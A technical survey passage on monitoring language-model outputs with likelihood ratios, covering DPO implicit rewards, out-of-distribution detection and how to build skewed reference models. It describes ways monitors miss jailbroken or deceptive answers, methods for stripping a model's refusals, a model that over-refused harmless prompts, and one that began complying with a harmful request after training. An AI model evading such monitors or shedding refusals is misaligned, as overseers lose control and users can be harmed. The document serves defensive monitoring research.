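Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, which changes the model's probabilities. This is why Kulynych and Asoodeh's bounds were loose for compressed copies of Llama. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a 4-bit copy complied at a rate close to the lower bound, so at least part of the wide range between the bounds reflected a real change in behavior.

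### When the distributions barely overlap

Classifiers have more trouble learning the ratio of two distributions when the distributions are easy to tell apart. For a bad text with a ratio of 1,000, the correct c is 0.999 and the logistic loss is 0.001. For a ratio of 1,000,000, the loss is 0.000001. Confusing the two ratios therefore barely changes the loss. But it matters to an operator, because at the earlier base rate of one bad answer in 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 gives a 9% chance that the text is bad, while a ratio of 1,000,000 gives a 99% chance.

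Gutmann and Hyvärinen advised choosing noise that resembles the data for a similar reason. If the problem is too easy, a classifier can solve it without learning much about the data's structure. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the *density-chasm problem*. In their experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well while the KL divergence stayed below about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and were often severely wrong above that. Two language models that differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token reach 20 nats in a 200-token answer. In a one-dimensional test, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

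Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate distributions, here m₁ and m₂, and estimate the ratio in steps:

q/g = (q/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × (m₂/g)

Neighboring distributions are similar enough that a classifier cannot easily separate them, so it has to learn their ratio accurately. Multiplying the ratios between neighbors gives the full ratio because the intermediate terms cancel. Rhodes and colleagues create the intermediate samples by blending one sample from each end. For discrete data, they take some positions from one sample and the rest from the other.

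In the one-dimensional test, the telescoping method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On Gaussian data with 320 dimensions, it gave accurate estimates at 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20. It also worked at about 35 nats on grids of handwritten characters, treated as discrete data. One weakness is that each classifier trains on a different part of the chain, but all of them must score the same input. This caused no trouble in the experiments, though Rhodes and colleagues say it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) tackles the same problem with multinomial logistic regression, a classifier for several classes.

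Rhodes and colleagues did not use sentences in any of their experiments, and splicing words from two unrelated answers would produce nonsense that neither distribution contains. A pair of language models avoids this particular problem because neither model learns its probabilities by telling the two kinds of text apart, and their ratio is already a product of smaller ratios, one for each token.

### The implicit reward

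Developers often already have a suitable pair of models, because a common form of preference training produces one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. The language model then trains to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the version from before this training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

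trained(answer) = reference(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt sum to one. To check the solution, call this distribution π* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(trained ‖ π*). The KL divergence is zero only when the trained model equals π*, so π* is the maximum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

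reward = β × log[trained(answer) / reference(answer)] + β × log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer and would take too much computation to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so log Z cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the language model on the comparisons with a logistic loss, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends on the prompt alone.

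The *implicit reward* is β times the log-likelihood ratio of the trained model to the reference. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reuses it as a reward model after DPO training.

For a monitor, the missing term matters. Suppose a developer uses preference training to turn the monitored model into a skewed reference, with a reward of 3 for harmful answers, 0 for harmless ones and β equal to 1. The skewed-minus-monitored score then depends on how often the monitored model already gives harmful answers to the prompt:

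| Harmful share of the monitored model's answers | log Z | Score of a harmful answer | Score of a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary prompt) | 0.17 | 2.83 | −0.17 |
| 90% (successful jailbreak) | 2.90 | 0.10 | −2.90 |

Harmful answers score 3 higher than harmless ones on both prompts, as the reward requires. But a single threshold of 1 catches the harmful answer on the ordinary prompt and misses the one after the jailbreak. This can happen because preference training only has to rank answers to the same prompt, while a monitor has to compare answers to different prompts.

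### How well the implicit reward generalizes

The implicit reward is usually compared with an *explicit* reward model, which adds a layer to the same language model to compute a single number from its activations. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time and measured how often each kind ranked the preferred answer first. On held-out data from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. The shortfall was modest, with a reported mean drop in accuracy of 3% for the implicit reward and a maximum of 7%.

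Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to wording. They trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written answers of each kind, and then tested paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit rewards were right in about 2% of cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their analysis of the training updates explains how a ranking can reverse. Raising the probability of one token can lower that of another token that would fit in the same place, even if the two mean the same thing. With only eight answers to learn from, the experiment is an extreme case, but the effect also appeared in larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

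| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

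The implicit reward did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. This does not contradict Lin and colleagues, who did not test code or reasoning. Both studies suggest that a monitor built from a DPO pair will be less reliable than an explicit classifier trained on the same examples when familiar misbehavior is worded in new ways.

Razin and colleagues also showed that a model's probabilities can identify good answers even when the model cannot produce them. They trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not generate any valid routes. A skewed reference might likewise recognize a harmful plan that it could not write.

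### Safety training as ratio matching

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, extend the derivation to safety by subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the ideal safe model satisfies:

safe(A)/safe(B) = reference(A)/reference(B) × (odds that people find A more helpful than B)^(1/β) × exp(−C × (u_A − u_B)/β)

Here u is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If answers A and B are equally helpful and only B is unsafe, the log-likelihood ratio of the safe model to the reference is higher for A by C/β. In theory, comparing a safety-trained model with its earlier version therefore separates safe from unsafe answers to the same prompt. But the ratio also increases with helpfulness, so an unsafe answer can still score higher than a safe one if its advantage in helpfulness is larger than C. Nguyen and colleagues use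 the ratio only for training and do not test it as a detector.

Their method trains the model until its ratios match those implied by the preference and safety labels. It measures the mismatch with Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) had used this family to unify earlier methods of ratio estimation. With one member of the family, the method reproduces SafeDPO, an existing safety method, and provides a derivation for a safety margin that SafeDPO's inventors had added as a heuristic.

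Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 27,000 labeled comparisons. Two other models scored the answers, and the new method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than four alternatives. A very large penalty C makes training unstable, so they swap the labels when people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and drop pairs in which both answers are unsafe. C still needs tuning after these changes. On the smaller model, 30 worked best among eight values from 5 to 50, and the answers became less harmless again from 40 upward.

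## Out-of-distribution detection: why a second model helps

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the data used to fit a model or a monitor. An operator who cannot list every way a model might misbehave could try to flag anything unfamiliar. The obvious score needs only one model, but it failed on images, which led researchers to try likelihood ratios.

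### The failure of a single likelihood

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density to the training data and flagging every input whose density falls below a threshold. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes setting the threshold so that, for example, 95% of the training distribution lies above it. A perplexity filter applies the same idea to text.

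In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact density of any image. They measured density in *bits per dimension*, which is its negative base-2 logarithm, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means the model assigns the image a higher density.

| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
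|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign images than to images of the kind they were trained on. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.08 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores shifted, so a few odd images do not explain the result. The same happened with two other types of generative model, including PixelCNN, which produces an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model produces text. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result.

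*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the effect with Glow and also found it in a diffusion model. The models ranked four image collections in much the same order, regardless of which one they were trained on.

### Simple inputs and typical inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that house numbers score higher than CIFAR-10 images because they "sit inside" that dataset. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. If the model's log-density curves downward from a central peak, images closer to the center score higher. For one version of Glow, an approximation based on this curvature predicts that house numbers will score higher whatever values training gives the model's parameters. Making images grayer, which moves their pixels toward the middle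 of the range, raised their likelihood, and images of a single color scored highest.

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) attributes the effect to image complexity. Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat color. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They also compressed images from many collections with ordinary image software. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would have detected foreign images about as well as the model did.

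*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to background statistics. In the clothing and digit images, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Similarly, a model trained on DNA sequences from known bacteria gave likelihoods that depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. That share varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a species is new.

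These accounts overlap because a mostly black image is simple and varies little. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* adds one reason that training does not remove the problem, which is that models like Glow learn how neighboring pixels relate, and those relations are similar in many kinds of image.

*Typicality* is a different explanation. The most probable single outcome may almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that nearly every real run is one of them. Bishop's detector would give 100 heads in a row the best possible score. Similarly, when a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, each repetition becomes highly probable.

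The *typical set* contains the outcomes whose average log-probability is close to the average for the whole distribution. For the coin, that average is −0.67 per toss, and 100 heads scores −0.51, which is too high to be typical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low, and reports that this catches the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. As Serrà and colleagues point out, the test works on batches of inputs of the same kind, but a monitor often has to judge a single text.

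A two-sided threshold also helps only when out-of-distribution inputs have unusually high or low likelihoods. In Ren and colleagues' DNA experiment, the likelihoods of known and unknown bacteria mostly overlapped, so a cutoff at either end could not cleanly separate the unknown ones.

### Canceling the background

Ren and colleagues' remedy is a *background model*, a reference model that captures general statistics of the data so that they cancel out of the score. It takes four steps:

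1. Train a main model on the familiar data.
2. Make corrupted copies of those data by picking positions at random and replacing each with a different value. Corrupting 10% to 20% of positions usually worked well.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the corrupted copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights. The corruption destroys specific patterns, such as the outline of a shirt, but leaves broad statistics mostly intact.
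4. Subtract the second model's log-probability from the first's. A low result suggests an unfamiliar input.

The justification starts from the assumption that an input consists of a background part and a content part, generated independently. The probability of the whole is then a product:

p(input) = p × p(content)

If both models predict the background equally well, its factor cancels and only the ratio for the content remains. On familiar inputs, the main model should predict the content better because it was trained on intact content. On unfamiliar inputs, neither model has learned to predict the content, so the log-likelihood ratio stays near zero.

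These invented log-probabilities show how the ranking can reverse:

| | Background, both models | Content, main model | Content, background model | Main model's total | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt (familiar) | −200 | −300 | −420 | −500 | 120 |
| Digit (foreign) | −100 | −350 | −355 | −450 | 5 |

The main model alone ranks the digit as more familiar. The ratio correctly favors the shirt.

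The cancellation depends on how the corruption affects the second model's predictions of the background. If the corruption also made that model worse at predicting black areas, lowering its log-likelihood by 150 on the digit and 30 on the shirt, the ratios would become 155 and 150, and the digit would again look more familiar. With too little corruption, the second model would learn the content too, and every ratio would shrink toward zero. Ren and colleagues therefore tuned the corruption rate on a separate set of OOD examples, though they also showed that simulated examples can be used instead.

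For DNA, they trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, tuned the method on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. Each input was a fragment 250 letters long. The method improved the AUROC in all three experiments:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
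| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Later-discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On the DNA data, the likelihood ratio did best of all the methods compared, but it would make a poor alarm because its false positive rate was 47% at 80% recall. New bacteria were harder to detect the more closely they resembled the known ones genetically.

Ren and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to tell intact data from corrupted data. In theory, its log-odds estimate the same ratio as the two models do. Yet its AUROC for telling clothing from digits was 0.455, against 0.994 for the two models. Digits are neither intact nor corrupted clothing, so the classifier's training did not determine how it should score them. The architectures also differed, but this is the study's clearest evidence for using two generative models when the inputs of interest come from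 neither training set.

### A compressor as the reference

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a file compressor. A lossless compressor that stores an input in L bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−L, since a good code gives shorter names to likelier things. Their score is:

score = bits needed by the model − bits needed by the compressor

This score, the model's bits minus the compressor's, is a log-likelihood ratio with the compressor in the numerator, so a high score means the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.4 bits per dimension for an image of a house number and the compressor needs 2.0, while for an animal photo the model needs 3.5 and the compressor 4.2. The scores are 0.4 for the house number and −0.7 for the animal photo. The model needs fewer bits for the house number than for the animal photo, but the house number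 scores higher because the compressor, which contains no information about animals, needs even fewer bits for it than the model does.

For models trained on CIFAR-10, with a compressor called FLIF, the AUROC was:

| Foreign images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
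| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects, same style) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The ratio fixed the worst failures but helped much less when the foreign images were photographs of new objects in a familiar style. Even Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 overstates its ability to recognize new objects, because Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the images the model had trained on. In the same comparison, CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618, when they should score 0.5. A monitor looking for harmful answers in a model's usual style faces a task more like detecting CIFAR-100 images than detecting handwritten digits.

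### Can a ratio escape the theoretical objections?

Le Lan and Dinh argue that thresholds on density would be unreliable even with a perfect model. An invertible re-encoding of the data loses no information, so they reason that it should not change which objects count as anomalies. But it does change densities, because a density is probability per unit of volume, and re-encoding stretches some regions and squeezes others. The results of a density-based detector therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of data format.

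A point's density depends on how the data is encoded. If x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we record x² instead, the density is 5 where x = 0.1 and 0.56 where x = 0.9, although the underlying draws are the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some re-encoding can give every point any chosen density. Another can swap the densities of one normal point and one anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail too, because they use the same densities.

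The effect can be large. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the scores shifted by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. These shifts differed by up to 1.58 bits, more than the 1.08-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers.

Someone could reject the first premise and insist that one encoding is right. Le Lan and Dinh answer that this choice of encoding is prior knowledge about anomalies, which the detector's designer should state and justify.

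*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead attributes the failures on images to errors in the models' estimates. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this conclusion depends on the assumption that familiar and foreign data never overlap, so that a perfect model would give every foreign image a density of zero. They doubt this assumption because even slight random noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions.

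In principle, the re-encoding objection does not apply to a likelihood ratio, because re-encoding multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. In the example above, a second density of 2x has a ratio to the first of 0.2 at x = 0.1. After squaring, the second density is 1 and the first is 5, so the ratio is still 0.2. In practice, the ratio can still depend on the encoding because of how the reference is built. Dauncey and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues' corruption draws replacement pixels uniformly, and values that are uniform in one color format are not uniform in another.

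Text has probabilities instead of densities, so this proof does not apply to it directly, but Le Lan and Dinh see a similar problem in the choice of what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise refuses in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.0006, so a likelihood filter flags refusals as anomalies even though the model refuses 60% of the time. If a reference model refuses half as often and is also equally likely to use each wording, the likelihood ratio for every refusal is 2, however many wordings there are.

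The second objection, which is harder to answer, is a proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assuming something about which outliers matter. For any score with any threshold, there is an outlier distribution on which the monitor does worse than chance. Suppose a monitor flags texts that make up 5% of harmless traffic, and the outlier distribution is the harmless distribution with those texts removed. The monitor catches none of these outliers, while flagging 5% of texts at random would catch 5% of them.

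The claim that these outliers can be ignored because they look just like harmless texts is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. An attacker who can choose among harmful texts may look for ones that a monitor does not flag.

This objection also applies to ratios. The reference model is a guess about where outliers come from, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only if that guess is right. Bishop's detector relies on a guess too because, as Le Lan and Dinh explain, thresholding a density is equivalent to thresholding its ratio to a uniform density, which treats every possible input as an equally likely outlier. For text, this means assuming that outliers are strings of random characters.

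Zhang and Wischik conclude in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a repair, with each proposed reference model standing in for the unknown outliers. A reference model that represents the outliers poorly still gives poor results. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors trained with perturbed inputs fail on some OOD image datasets.

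### A pretrained model against its fine-tuned version

Large language models offer a more plausible stand-in than random noise. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a pretrained model to represent human language in general. They fine-tune a copy on the familiar domain and compute:

score = log p(text) under the pretrained model − log p(text) under the fine-tuned model

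A high score means the text looks like ordinary language but not like the domain. For example, someone who has fine-tuned a model on legal documents already has everything needed to test whether a new document is a legal one.

The most impressive results come from the easiest test, which used posts from online newsgroups as the familiar data and short sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar data. The likelihood from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio reached 1.000. However, reversing the likelihood's ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.992. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low value to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Flagging short texts would probably have worked nearly as well as the ratio, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the ratio recognizes unfamiliar content.

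Requests to digital assistants were a better test, because the familiar and unfamiliar examples came from the same collection and differed mainly in what the user wanted. These are the results for the same Llama model:

| Collection | Likelihood, AUROC | Ratio, AUROC | Ratio, false positive rate at 95% recall | Method using category labels, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 2.3% | 0.998 |
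| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 2.9% | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 38.4% | 0.982 |

The ratio beat the likelihood on all three datasets and was the best method that did not use labels for the familiar requests. It performed less well on CLINC150, where the familiar requests cover 150 categories. A general-purpose chatbot's harmless traffic is far more varied, so results there would probably be closer to those on CLINC150 than to those on the other two datasets.

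In 2022, Jin and colleagues found that the same ratio performed worse than their own method when they used GPT-2, a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale. But when they compared Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the larger model was not consistently better, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.002 on these three collections.

They also tried to detect questions outside a specialist model's field. Short questions carry little information, so they had the specialist answer each one and scored the question alone, the answer alone, or the answer given the question. The specialists were MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, and a similar model for law. The questions from outside these fields came from three general collections.

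| Specialist | Foreign questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The best score for the mathematics model was the worst for the law model on two of the three collections of foreign questions, and close to the worst on the third. An operator with no foreign questions to test on could not have known which score to choose. Scoring the answer alone was the only version that never fell below 0.5.

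The ratio may do poorly on the answer given the question partly because the fine-tuned model, which is the denominator, wrote these answers, so the limit derived earlier for text sampled from the denominator applies. That limit does not apply to the ratio for the answer alone.

The main competitors are detectors based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) found that a simple measure of the angle between embeddings outperformed the other detectors tested. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies embeddings to safety. Its system, T3, uses three embedding models to measure how closely a new text's surroundings match those of about 40,000 safe prompts, without learning from any harmful examples.

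Ganguly and colleagues object that the two-model ratio takes too much computation and assumes that the pretrained model covers every anomaly. The first objection seems too strong for finished texts, which each model can score in a single pass. T3 does add little computation, though. Even when it checked answers every 20 tokens, running time rose by less than 6%. The second objection restates the problem of the guess. Their listed baselines do not include the ratio, so their results do not show which approach detects more.

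### Unfamiliar and unwanted

T3 relies on the premise that attacks must depart from ordinary language. Its results suggest that this is often false. The two versions of T3 had these false positive rates at 95% recall:

| Harmful texts | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Six collections of toxic or hateful language | 2% to 21% |
| AdvBench | 16% to 17% |
| Five other collections used to test defenses against attacks | 45% to 88% |

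T3 would have to flag 59% to 67% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the requests in HarmBench, one of those five. A version of Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on harmful content, would have to flag 36%. A request for help with a crime can be short, fluent and polite, with nothing unusual about its language.

Even the good results on toxic language call for caution. The harmful examples came from collections such as online comments, while the safe examples came from datasets of instructions for chatbots, so T3 could have separated many of them by genre, just as length separated newsgroup posts from film reviews. A fairer test would include harmless comments among the safe examples.

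Harmless texts can be unfamiliar too. On OR-Bench, a set of acceptable prompts that resemble dangerous ones, T3's false positive rate was 22% to 25% at 95% recall, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3. A likelihood ratio against a pretrained model has the same problem because it measures how far a text departs from the familiar domain. It may be high when a user switches to an uncommon language or asks about a rare disease, and low for a deceptive answer in the model's normal style. The MOOD benchmark tests monitors on alignment failures themselves.

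Zhang and colleagues' experiments on spam show how much detection improves when the reference model is trained on examples of the unwanted behavior. They first fine-tuned Llama only on legitimate messages and compared it with the original pretrained model. Then they replaced the pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned on spam, which is a skewed reference for spam. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The last column gives results for RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained as an ordinary spam classifier.

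| Messages | Likelihood, no spam examples | Ratio to pretrained model | Ratio to spam model | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On text messages, the ratio to the pretrained model did worse than likelihood alone. Spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. A model of ordinary language also assigns these spellings low probability, so the pretrained model was a poor stand-in for a model of spam. With the spam model, the false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 49% to zero.

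The ordinary classifier did about as well from the same kind of examples, so the gain came mainly from training on examples of spam. Both methods also had an advantage because the test spam came from the same collections as their training spam. An operator who expects new kinds of misbehavior could compute both ratios. They share a denominator, the model fine-tuned on harmless text, so scoring a finished text with both takes three passes, one more than a single ratio needs.

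## How a skewed reference model is made, and what else it learns

Zhang and colleagues could train a reference model for spam detection on real spam. No similar dataset exists for the ways a deployed model might one day deceive its users, so an operator has to produce the behavior first. Every way of doing this also changes other things about the model, and the log-likelihood ratio adds up all the differences between two models. The central requirement is therefore that the skewed reference and the model it is compared with differ only in the unwanted trait.

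### Four ways to make one

The most direct way to make a skewed reference model is to fine-tune a copy of the monitored model on examples of the bad behavior. The copy also learns the examples' subject, format and length. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's answers averaged 68 tokens, versus 496 for the original, and contained more made-up facts.

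Length alone can distort the score. Suppose the skewed reference stops at the end of each sentence with probability 0.30, and the comparison model with probability 0.02. Each time the answer continues, the ratio is multiplied by 0.70/0.98. Over 20 sentences, this makes the ratio about 840 times smaller, however harmful the answer is.

Fine-tuning can also produce side effects while the trait barely shows. Kempf and colleagues examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Two automated methods for describing how the answers had changed did not detect this assumption, which rarely showed in answers to ordinary prompts. The methods did detect that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, and that they sometimes repeated themselves or broke off.

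Removing refusals requires no harmful text. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected a model's own refusals on one subject and trained a copy to make them less probable than they were in the original. These are the refusal rates for Mistral-7B, an open model:

| Prompts about | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others trained back in |
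|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |

Removing refusals about general safety also removed most of those about cybersecurity and bias. For the last column, Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals about the other subjects to the training data. Refusals about cybersecurity recovered fully, but those about bias and privacy recovered only in part.

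Removing a Qwen model's safety refusals had little effect on its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.2 points. Fine-tuning the model instead on answers written by SmolLM, a small model, lowered the score by 6 points, so a reference model may also pick up the weaknesses of whichever model wrote its examples.

A reference model without refusals is more willing to answer, but not necessarily more harmful. In the Qwen copy, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 52% to 11%. If the monitored model answers such a prompt, the skewed-minus-monitored score rises even though nothing is wrong. The Llama copy that Li and colleagues used against jailbreaks is a reference of this kind.

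The third method needs no training. An operator runs the monitored model a second time with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that tells it to misbehave. Both runs use the same weights, so they have the same abilities and no fine-tuning artefacts. But the wording of the instruction affects the score. For example, an instruction to mislead customers about refunds makes the word "refund" more likely in honest answers too. A safety-trained model may also refuse to follow the instruction. There is little direct evidence on this method. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* makes a similar contrast between two lines of reasoning, but uses the difference to steer a model's output.

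The last option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before safety training. A developer who has kept one doesn't have to make a new model. But the checkpoint differs from the final model in everything that later training taught, including the chat format and tone. Even two releases of one product can differ in style. Kempf and colleagues found that table use rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

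The earlier checkpoint may behave better than the later one. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the open model OLMo 2 1B before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before the training, but complied with the same request in 1 out of 100 attempts afterward.

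### What logit differences reveal

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a way to see what fine-tuning has changed. It uses *logits*, the scores a model gives to tokens before the software converts them into probabilities. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 random web texts.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
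3. List the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

An alternative to the last two steps uses non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens whose logits rise together. This can separate several subjects that a model learned at once.

The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. The third step therefore picks the tokens with the highest likelihood ratios. A monitor uses the same ratios, but only for the tokens that appear in the text.

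The lists revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the lists included "Technique", "Professional" and "Frozen". For a model that had learned to favor cats from training on number sequences, "cats" and "kitten" were near the top.

The lists also reflected style. One model had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word "smile", and its lists included "you" with a dash in front of it more often (55%) than "selfies" (52%). In a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalized words, which came from headings in the training documents. A Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning favored "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

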